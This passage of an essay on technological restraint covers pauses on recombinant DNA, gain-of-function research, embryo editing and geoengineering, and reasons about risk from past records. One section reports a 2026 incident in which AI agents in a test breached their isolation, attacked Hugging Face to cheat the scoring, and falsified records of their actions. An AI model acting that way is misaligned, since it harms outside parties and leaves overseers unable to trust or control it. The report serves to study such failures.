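On the last morning, Brenner asked for a vote on the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people opposed the final document. One was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now thought the proposed rules were too strict. The next day, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the document as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976 and did not substantially relax the restrictions until the end of 1978.

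The feared danger did not prove real. In 1977 scientists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. By 2004, Berg wrote, scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The moratorium therefore briefly delayed harmless work. Patients already had insulin from pigs and cattle when human insulin, the first drug made with the method, reached them in 1982.

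Berg considers the episode a success anyway, because the scientists gained the public's trust and avoided restrictive national laws. Others criticized them for keeping the decision to themselves. At the conference, the activist group Science for the People asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger say, but the participants never formally discussed the request. They also left biological warfare off the agenda.

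The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards but removes some paperwork for low-risk research.

Berg doubted that a similar conference would work for later disputes. In 1974 the researchers themselves raised the concerns, and they settled the matter before a lasting opposition formed. Later controversies have involved more money and deeper moral disagreement. There was already commercial interest in the 1970s, though. Stanford applied for a patent on the method during the moratorium, and one of its inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, a year after the conference. If the fears had surfaced two years later, Berg would have been asking companies as well as professors to stop.

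### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The disputed kind makes a virus more deadly or contagious, usually to learn whether the same changes might happen naturally. Around 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Akst notes in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year.

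In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in government laboratories, the U.S. government stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). Researchers could still study natural strains, and agencies could make exceptions for urgent work. The government encouraged, but did not require, scientists with existing grants or private money to pause such experiments too.

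Officials planned for the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted three years and two months. They first identified 18 projects that it might cover. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said that it had stopped 21 projects, 10 of which had received funding through exemptions. Nobody seems to have accused American researchers of openly defying the pause, but people have disputed its scope. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by a campaign group, describes a plan to combine bat coronaviruses with MERS. NIH managers asked an internal committee whether the plan counted as gain-of-function research, and the committee let it go ahead.

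During the pause, advisers studied the policy more than the viruses. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* mentions a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, a paper on ethics and two national symposia. The government's biosecurity board took until 2016 to make its recommendations, although the original timetable allowed six months. In December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* replaced the pause with a special review of each proposal to create or use an enhanced virus that might cause a pandemic.

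The researchers whose bird flu experiments had started the dispute planned to resume them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter control, called the review "a small step forward" but thought it should reject such experiments. Another expert, Tom Inglesby, would have liked to see the review working before the pause ended. The new procedure may have prevented some dangerous work, but the pause had not made an enhanced flu virus less dangerous or produced a vaccine against it.

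Nobody has traced an outbreak to the experiments the pause covered. That is weak evidence of safety, because there were few such experiments and a single accident could start a pandemic. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and that dispute is the main reason American governments have since tightened the rules.

### The American restrictions since May 2025

The Biden administration wrote a broader review policy that was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also required agencies to suspend federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed the deadline. The new policy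 appeared on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that might have serious consequences for society and is likely to bring about any of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, recreating an extinct pathogen and creating mirror organisms. An independent board must review borderline projects. The ban has no end date, but officials must reconsider the policy at least every four years. Stopping all privately funded work would require further legislation.

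The 2014 pause covered three groups of viruses, whereas the new rules cover any biological agent that could harm people, animals or plants. The wider scope has drawbacks. In 2025 NIH and other agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that they remain suspended. Under the policy, the suspension lasts until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the review.

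Lipsitch, who wants strict rules, said officials could apply the new U.S. rules in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argued that ending some of this research would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. It is too early to know who is right, but restrictions that began with a few flu experiments now cover much of infectious disease research, and a temporary halt to funding has become a prohibition.

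### Heritable human genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that a child would pass on to descendants. The CRISPR method made such changes cheap and fairly precise after 2012. In 2015 several groups of scientists asked their colleagues not to use it to create babies. Berg and David Baltimore, who had organized Asilomar, signed one of the appeals. An international summit in Washington that December called clinical use irresponsible until there was good evidence of safety and a broad social consensus, but supported continued laboratory research, including on embryos that would not be implanted.

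These appeals were not legally binding, but many countries already prohibited the practice, and the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it since late 2015. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene *CCR5* so that the girls would resist HIV, although doctors had simpler ways to keep their HIV-positive father from infecting them. A third edited child was born later. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had advised against them, but nobody stopped him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged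 ethics documents and practiced medicine illegally, and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

The breach led to calls for a firmer moratorium. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, proposed in *Nature* that governments allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, spent about two years consulting other countries and had broad support at home. Governments never adopted the plan as an international agreement. In 2025, three cell and gene therapy organizations asked for a ten-year moratorium, while at least two American startups announced plans to work toward editing embryos.

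As far as anyone knows, He Jiankui is the only person who has broken the restraint. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but the health ministry called this premature, and there is no sign that he went ahead.

In 2020 a team at Columbia University tried to repair a mutation that causes blindness in embryos and found that the procedure often made them lose much or all of the chromosome being edited. The danger to children was therefore real, at least with the methods of the time. He Jiankui's own data suggested that the twins carried different edits in different cells, and none of the edits matched the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. Little is publicly known about the children's health.

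This is probably the best example of restraint that allowed people to learn while they waited, because laboratory work on embryos could reveal the danger without anyone being born. It also sacrificed fairly little, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one.

### Solar geoengineering experiments

In a nonbinding 2010 decision, the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should not take place until it had a better scientific basis. They made an exception for small, controlled studies. Protests and funders have since stopped several experiments in solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to change the climate), though the exception would probably have covered them.

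The British project SPICE planned in 2011 to pump about 150 liters of water through a hose to a balloon one kilometer up. The test involved no reflective particles. The project's funders delayed the test so that the team could consult the public, and the project's leader canceled it in 2012, partly because people connected with the project had applied for a patent on the technology.

Harvard researchers on a project called SCoPEx planned to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust in the stratosphere and measure how it spread. In 2021 they wanted to test their balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting for a public discussion in Sweden. The balloon never flew, and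 Harvard ended the project in March 2024. That spring the city of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier, although consultants had found no significant health risk.

The researchers complied in all three cases. Scientists continued to study geoengineering with computer models, but the halts left them with almost no outdoor measurements and no agreed procedure for approving the next experiment.

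None of the canceled solar geoengineering tests could have changed the climate. Opponents feared mainly that small experiments would lead to large ones and give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. Canceling a test cannot show whether they were right. The restraint also mostly affected people who had asked for permission. In 2022 a startup called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulfur dioxide in Mexico without consulting anyone. Mexico then said it would ban such experiments, and the company carried on in the United States. In 2025 another company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop reflective particles, and a British government agency agreed to pay for small outdoor tests. The universities whose tests were canceled had been more open than these companies, so stopping only the universities may have made the field less accountable.

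### Collections of abandoned technologies

Five cases are a small sample, but two collections offer more. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog draws on an unfinished survey of publicly documented technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. They range from an early Soviet computer network to weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Most impressively, he reports that governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. Nine states have such weapons today, so at least 70 percent of the programs did not lead to a lasting arsenal. But some never got far, and others ended because an ally offered protection or applied pressure.

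Maas includes delays with any cause, and some had nothing to do with caution. English inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Drivers in the early 1900s turned away from electric cars partly because gasoline cars seemed more masculine. These examples are evidence against the idea that a useful technology always arrives as soon as it is possible, but they don't show how a government could delay a dangerous one on purpose.

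Even where people did worry about risk, the technology may have failed for other reasons:

| Abandoned project | Concern at the time | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | A crash could spread radioactive material | Very high cost; missiles could do the job |
| Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima | Destruction on the scale of a continent | No military use that smaller bombs could not serve |
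| Project West Ford, a belt of copper needles in orbit for radio signals | Astronomers feared interference and debris | Communications satellites worked better, and the US had already launched one set of needles |
| Excalibur, a space-based missile defense using X-ray lasers | Arms control treaties | Engineers never built a laser that worked well enough |

Maas thinks historians can also err in the other direction. Once a government has dropped a project, people tend to assume it was never practical, even if officials at the time believed it would work and stopped for moral or political reasons. He admits that motives are hard to separate, but thinks concern about risk, treaty commitments, national reputation or public pressure was decisive in a few cases.

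AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition. A case qualifies only if someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes a company that drops an unprofitable product or a general who rejects a bomb that might kill his own troops. AI Impacts finds candidates by brainstorming, asking others and reading, then picks a promising one and records how much value someone gave up and why.

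That procedure is good for finding out whether people ever resist temptation and why, but it can't show how often they do, because it doesn't count those who gave in. The definition also fits existential risk imperfectly, because a developer who believes that a technology might kill everyone has a selfish reason to stop. The project is therefore most relevant to developers who doubt the danger and need someone else to restrain them.

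In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace listed vaccines against group A streptococcus as an example of research that was held back. She said the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year. American regulators prevented human trials of the vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s because of safety concerns. This suggests that restraint can last for decades despite enormous lost benefits, if the people who would benefit are scattered and mostly unaware of what they are missing. The case is also a warning, since the restraint may well have led to far more deaths than it prevented.

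### What the record can and cannot show

Past cases prove that restraint is possible, which refutes the claim that people always build whatever they can, but they are a poor guide to how likely restraint is to succeed. Maas points out that failures of arms control are famous while unbuilt weapons get little attention, and a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no record. The historical record therefore probably undercounts successes. But lists of successes leave out most of the technologies that people worried about and built anyway, and nobody knows which error is larger.

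The record is more informative about how long temporary restraint lasts:

| Restraint | Intended length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, spring 1939 | Until publication was clearly harmless | About three weeks |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until the hazards were better understood, with a conference planned for early 1975 | Seven months |
| Bird flu transmission, 2012 | 60 days | One year |
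| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Less than a year | Three years and two months |
| US suspension, May 2025 | New policy due in 120 days | More than 14 months, since the suspension outlasted the policy's arrival |
| SCoPEx flight, 2021 | Until a public discussion had taken place | Never resumed |

Only the recombinant DNA moratorium ended roughly when its organizers had planned. They had set a date for the conference, and the people deciding whether to end the moratorium were losing research time themselves. The later pauses on virus research lasted until officials ended them, and those officials lost nothing by being late. A halt planned for one year will therefore probably last longer, unless the people running it have a reason to finish.

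The cases are less useful for judging whether a pause makes a technology safer. The recombinant DNA moratorium is the only one after which researchers developed a new physical safeguard and were then required to use it. Most of the others led mainly to reports, review boards and rules. Those can also reduce risk, but they don't make the technology itself less dangerous if someone ignores them.

Few of the cases involved a technology with large and immediate commercial or military value. Scientists kept fission research secret because of its military value, and doing so helped their own side. Restraint was often brief when it required states to give up a military advantage to their rivals. The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958, for example, lasted less than three years. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted much longer, but the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

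### What the lasting cases have in common

Restraint lasted longest where those holding back gave up little. Embryo testing meets most of the need for heritable editing, and no country yet depends on solar geoengineering. Even the states that abandoned nuclear weapons programs often had an ally's protection. But the French physicists who refused Szilard's request thought they would lose reputation and funding by agreeing, and nobody had offered them anything in return. Breit's promise to record the original dates was a small concession that addressed one of the reasons for refusing.

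Restraint was also easier when a few people controlled something every researcher needed. Breit only had to persuade the editors of the main journals, and NIH could stop most American virus experiments by withholding money. The Harvard team could not fly without a launch company. These controls worked only when researchers could not avoid them. He Jiankui got around the hospital ethics committee with forged papers, and Make Sunsets needed little more than balloons.

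The restrained activity was also usually easy to recognize. Implanting an edited embryo, for example, is a clear-cut act, and the resulting child is hard to hide for long. Gain-of-function research was harder to define, because what counts depends on what an experimenter expects a virus to do, and American officials have changed the definition repeatedly since 2014.

Strong disapproval helped maintain the restraint where the law was weak. Most geneticists condemned He Jiankui, and no prominent scientist has openly repeated his experiment. Disapproval is less reliable when many people expect to benefit from a technology, or when those who want it do not care what scientists think of them.

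Maas also found, in his own cases, that people gave up a project more readily when it needed many years of work with no profitable product along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. He thinks both conditions are weaker or missing in AI, where companies can sell each model while they develop the next.

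## Does the absence of past catastrophes count against restraint?

The recombinant DNA moratorium delayed research because of a danger that turned out not to exist, and critics of restraint regard that as typical. People have been inventing things for thousands of years, and as far as anyone knows, no civilization has destroyed itself with its own invention. Bostrom himself calls the overall effect so far overwhelmingly positive. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen in the last two centuries. Vaccines, railways and electric power all spread before anyone could have proved them safe, and a society that had waited for proof would be poorer and sicker today. Critics can accept that some risk exists and still argue that this much experience should outweigh Bostrom's thought experiment about an urn.

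### Alarms that proved false

Some of the most frightening warnings came from physicists. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer ordered further calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Later, people worried that particle accelerators might destroy the planet by creating a stable black hole or destabilizing the vacuum of space. Physicists calculated that the chance was negligible, and the accelerators have done no such harm.

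According to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), many people at the start of the nuclear age expected nuclear war to follow quickly unless governments banned the weapons or put them under international control. The weapons spread to nine countries, but nobody has used one in war since 1945.

The physicists' alarms did little harm because calculations could settle them without a long halt to research. The prediction of nuclear war is harder to judge. It was wrong about the timing, but the weapons still exist, and if a nuclear war broke out next year, the prediction would look premature rather than false. More generally, people can't be sure whether a technology will prove catastrophic as long as it remains in use.

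### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much a clean record should reassure someone who starts out knowing nothing. Suppose that, before the first draw, every possible share of black balls from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the share is *q*, the chance of *n* harmless draws in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Averaged over all values of *q*, that is 1/(*n* + 1), and the average chance of *n* + 1 harmless draws is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next draw is harmless too, given that the first *n* were. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that the next ball is black is

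1/(*n* + 2)

The same reasoning gives the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 harmless draws, the results are:

| Further draws | Chance of at least one black ball |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent |
| 10 | 1 percent |
| 100 | 9 percent |
| 1,000 | 50 percent |
| 10,000 | 91 percent |

Critics of restraint can cite the top row and advocates the fourth, and both would be applying the rule correctly. However many inventions are in the record, the rule gives roughly even odds of a black ball among the next inventions of the same number. If people now invent things faster than they used to, those inventions will arrive in less time than the earlier ones did.

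The 50 percent figure depends heavily on the uniform prior, which doesn't allow any real chance that the urn has no black balls. Other starting beliefs lead to very different conclusions from the same 1,000 harmless draws:

| Belief before the first draw | Chance that the next ball is black | Chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely | 1 in 1,002 | 50 percent |
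| Any share from 0 to 0.1 percent is equally likely | about 1 in 2,400 | 32 percent |
| Even odds that there are no black balls; otherwise any share from 0 to 0.1 percent | about 1 in 6,200 | 12 percent |
| Even odds that there are no black balls; otherwise any share from 0 to 100 percent | about 1 in a million | 0.05 percent |

The last two rows differ so much because a long harmless record is much better evidence against common black balls than against rare ones. If 1 ball in 100 were black, 1,000 harmless draws in a row would happen about once in 23,000 tries. If 1 in 10,000 were black, it would happen 90 percent of the time. Someone who always thought that black balls were rare, if they existed, has therefore learned little from the record.

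### Are new technologies like old ones?

Laplace's rule also treats all draws as alike. But no improvement to the plow could have destroyed civilization, so a thousand harmless farm tools provide little evidence about engineered viruses. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 past inventions were powerful enough to destroy civilization. Then only those 10 draws are relevant, and the rule gives an 8 percent chance that the next powerful technology is a black ball and a 48 percent chance that at least one of the next ten is.

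Those figures are no more reliable than the reassuring ones. With a record of 10, the answer depends mostly on the prior, and for the first technology of a completely new kind the rule gives a chance of one half, which nobody should believe. Critics can also argue that newer technologies arrive in a world with better medicine and stricter regulation, so they should be safer than the record suggests. Hanson has requested data on whether small groups are becoming more destructive. A clear trend in either direction would show how far old inventions are a guide to new ones. Without such a trend, people have to examine the particular technology.

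### A record that only survivors can read

Some writers doubt that the absence of past catastrophes is evidence of safety at all. Anyone who looks back will find that their species survived, however dangerous the past was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate this selection effect with volcanoes. Suppose that a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given period, and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, and 5 of the other 50 survive one. Of the 55 worlds where people remain, only 5 have an eruption in their past. People who relied on that record would put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11, when it is really 1 in 2. If nobody could survive an eruption, nobody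 would ever find one in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for such events. Their main concern was natural disasters, but the argument seems to apply to black balls as well, since a civilization that draws one leaves nobody to record it.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is largely a mistake. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after a great many generations, and Jill, who studies Earth at the same time from a safe planet. Jill could have seen Earth's people die out, so when she finds that they have survived for so long, she should conclude that fatal volcanic eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything Jill knows about Earth. He also knows that he is Jack, but this has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion. Thomas compares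 them to someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row and infers that it hardly ever lands heads.

In his view, the 5.5-fold correction doesn't account for how unlikely humanity would be to survive if eruptions were that common. Humanity would have a 0.25 percent chance of lasting ten periods if the chance of an eruption in each period were 50 percent, compared with 43 percent if it were 1 in 11. Survivors see fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce on average, but their survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. In a long record these two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true rate.

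Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the usual way, even when the outcome affects how many observers will exist. He expects this to be controversial. Some philosophers think that learning which person you are can be evidence about how many people there will be. But the anthropic shadow can also disappear under a rival theory. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* analyzes the Cold War using the self-sampling assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers. It starts with even odds between a high nuclear risk, with a 1 percent chance of surviving the Cold War, and a low one, with a 90 percent chance. After survival, the probability that the risk was high falls from 50 to 1.1 percent.

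The fall is so steep because a 99 percent chance of extinction is an extreme hypothesis. If high risk had meant a 50 percent chance of survival, its probability would have fallen only to 36 percent. Thomas's argument is persuasive, and critics of restraint can reasonably treat the absence of past catastrophes as evidence. But surviving once is only weak evidence against a danger that people had a fair chance of surviving anyway.

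### Two hundred thousand years of survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the longest record, humanity's own survival, to estimate an upper limit on the total extinction risk from asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural causes, including unknown ones. If the yearly extinction rate is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, they would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, the level at which they would have had a 10 percent chance. The 2-million-year history of the genus *Homo* suggests that it is below 1 in 870,000.

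Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked for survivorship bias. A species might need a very long time to produce scientists, in which case any scientist would find a long past. In their basic model, accounting for this never raised the bounds by more than a factor of two. If extinction were common, the few species that produced scientists would usually have done so early and would see a short history. The record could be badly misleading only if science almost always took about 200,000 years to develop, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks the bounds don't need correcting for this bias at all. They also agree with the fossil record, in which related species such as *Homo erectus* lasted more than a million years.

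These bounds don't cover new technologies, because they apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. The record for nuclear weapons is 81 years long. By the standard that rules out a natural extinction risk above 1 in 87,000 a year, that record rules out only a risk above about 2.8 percent a year. There is no record for mirror bacteria. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, and give the Cuban missile crisis as an example. President Kennedy put the chance that the crisis would lead to war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the highest of their bounds for all natural causes combined.

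### Castle Bravo

A record of survival can't contain an existential catastrophe, so the most informative events in it may be smaller failures, which show how well people estimate dangers and prepare for mistakes. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed even more. Fallout exposed about 665 people on inhabited islands to too much radiation and poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

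Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the physicists got this calculation wrong and not the one about igniting the atmosphere. The point also applies to other reassuring calculations. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. If one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and the true chance in those cases averages 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of error.

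*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history written for the US Defense Department, gives a less alarming account. The test's scientific staff had asked the designers for the highest possible yield, and the designers reported 15 megatons eleven days before the test. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told his staff to base safety plans for personnel on an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. Kunkle and Ristvet also believe that fallout would have reached the islands even if the bomb had performed as expected, because the cloud would still have been enormous.

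The prediction for the test was therefore wrong, and one safety margin held while another failed. Such margins work when the worst case is local. Ogle could keep aircraft farther from a bomb that might be twice as powerful as planned, but he could not have moved anyone to safety if the atmosphere had ignited.

People did learn from the accident. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the public outcry contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The treaty came in 1963, nine years after the explosion.

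### How close was nuclear war?

Historians disagree about how much luck it took to get through the Cold War. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, concludes from declassified documents and interviews that "the world has, indeed, been lucky." It says that on several occasions individuals prevented disaster by using their own judgment, often disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge had almost always been careful and that the world had not come very close to disaster. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, argues that there may have been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

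The absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If each of the 49 episodes had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been 61 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, it would have been 95 percent. The peaceful outcome therefore favors the lower figure by only about 1.6 to 1, even though the chance of at least one war would have been 39 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second.

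A better approach is to ask what kept each episode from becoming a catastrophe. If a planned safeguard caught a false alarm, that is evidence that the system works, and the same safeguard may catch the next one. If an officer prevented disaster by ignoring the rules, a different officer might have followed them. Secrecy makes such research difficult. The political scientist Andrew Bennett warns that public lists of close calls will always be biased and incomplete, but thinks better lists could help set a lower limit on the risk, since there were presumably more close calls than anyone has made public. That would work only if historians could agree on which of the known episodes were close calls.

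### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Many of the agents began working together and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents that were often unreliable.

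Amodei admits that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal and the failure occurred at one company. He still considers it a warning, because the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and more capable agents could do far more damage. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get."

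The same facts support a more hopeful reading, in which technologies become safe, much as aviation did, because engineers find small failures and fix them before larger ones happen. OpenAI admitted outside investigators within weeks, gave them more than a thousand unedited transcripts and let them publish their findings. Developers everywhere now know far more about how groups of agents can misbehave than they did in June, and they learned it with little harm done.

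For this to work, people have to notice the small failures and correct them in time. METR mentions earlier incidents during training, which evidently had not led to a sufficient fix, and a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions, which would make future failures harder to find. It is also unclear whether a safeguard stopped the attack. Activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and METR does not know why so many ended at once.

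This evidence favors Amodei's reading for AI, though the hopeful reading could still prove right if developers correct the faults faster than their models improve. With other technologies, there may not be any small failures to learn from. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe imagine researchers publishing a new technique in synthetic biology and a blogger explaining two days later how anyone could use it for mass destruction. They also doubt that a visible danger leads to quick action, since more than half a century of obvious nuclear danger has produced only limited disarmament.

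### How far the record should move a reasonable person

For most inventions, nobody has a specific reason to fear a catastrophe. The absence of past catastrophes is then the best evidence available, and people should go ahead. Restraint becomes a serious option when specialists can describe how a particular technology might cause a catastrophe. The question is then how much their warning should count against the past record.

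Suppose the record suggests that 1 new technology in 1,000 is a black ball. Suppose also that specialists would raise the alarm about 90 percent of black balls and 1 percent of harmless technologies. When they do raise it, the chance that the technology is a black ball is

(0.001 × 0.9)/(0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01)

or about 8 percent. Roughly 11 alarms in 12 would be false, and ten in a row would all be false 42 percent of the time. A history of false alarms is therefore compatible with alarms that are well worth heeding, since few people would accept an 8 percent risk of ending civilization.

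The rate of false alarms still matters. If specialists raised the alarm about 1 harmless technology in 10, the chance would fall to 0.9 percent. This is a good reason to hold warnings to a higher standard before acting on them. The mirror-life scientists were initially skeptical and described a mechanism that others could partly check in the laboratory, so their warning deserves more weight than a general prediction that some new technology will end in disaster.

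The starting belief matters even more. Someone who started by putting the chance at one in a million, as in the last row of the table of starting beliefs, should raise it only to about 1 in 11,000 after a warning from the more careful specialists. For eight billion people, that is still an expected loss of about 700,000 lives. Avoiding that loss would justify giving up a mirror bacterium, from which few people expect much benefit, but not a medicine that would save millions.

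## Can restraint be enforced, and at what price?

Even if there are excellent reasons to give up mirror bacteria, doing so achieves little unless everyone who could make them holds back. Some people will disagree about the danger and go ahead openly, and others will hide their work. Stopping them may require powers that are themselves dangerous.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that ten laboratories can each create a dangerous organism. All want to do what is best for humanity, but each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the benefits outweigh the risks. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. With 50 laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about 92 percent.

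Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this as a problem that arises whenever any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. If each of *N* members has a chance *p* of taking a harmful step by mistake, the chance that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This can happen even when nobody is selfish or reckless and the members' average judgment is correct, because the most optimistic member makes the decision. In one of their examples, the step has a true value of −1, and each member's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16 percent chance of thinking the step worthwhile, so with only four members, the chance that someone takes it is about even.

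The formula assumes that the mistakes are independent. Laboratories that read the same journals will often be wrong together, so 40 percent is probably too high for ten of them. The true figure would still be more than 5 percent unless they always agreed.

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four had kept it secret. Then the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it, in the belief that secrecy was fueling the Cold War.

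Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Members can share their evidence and reasoning, although that doesn't help if the evidence is itself the dangerous secret. A member who can't consult the others can ask what the step would be worth if all the others had considered it and decided against it, since only then does one member's choice make a difference. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act if they estimate the step's value at anything above zero, but each member of a group of four should act only if their estimate is above 1. Members can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide, by following existing law, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. Scientists created such a procedure for themselves with the recombinant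 DNA moratorium.

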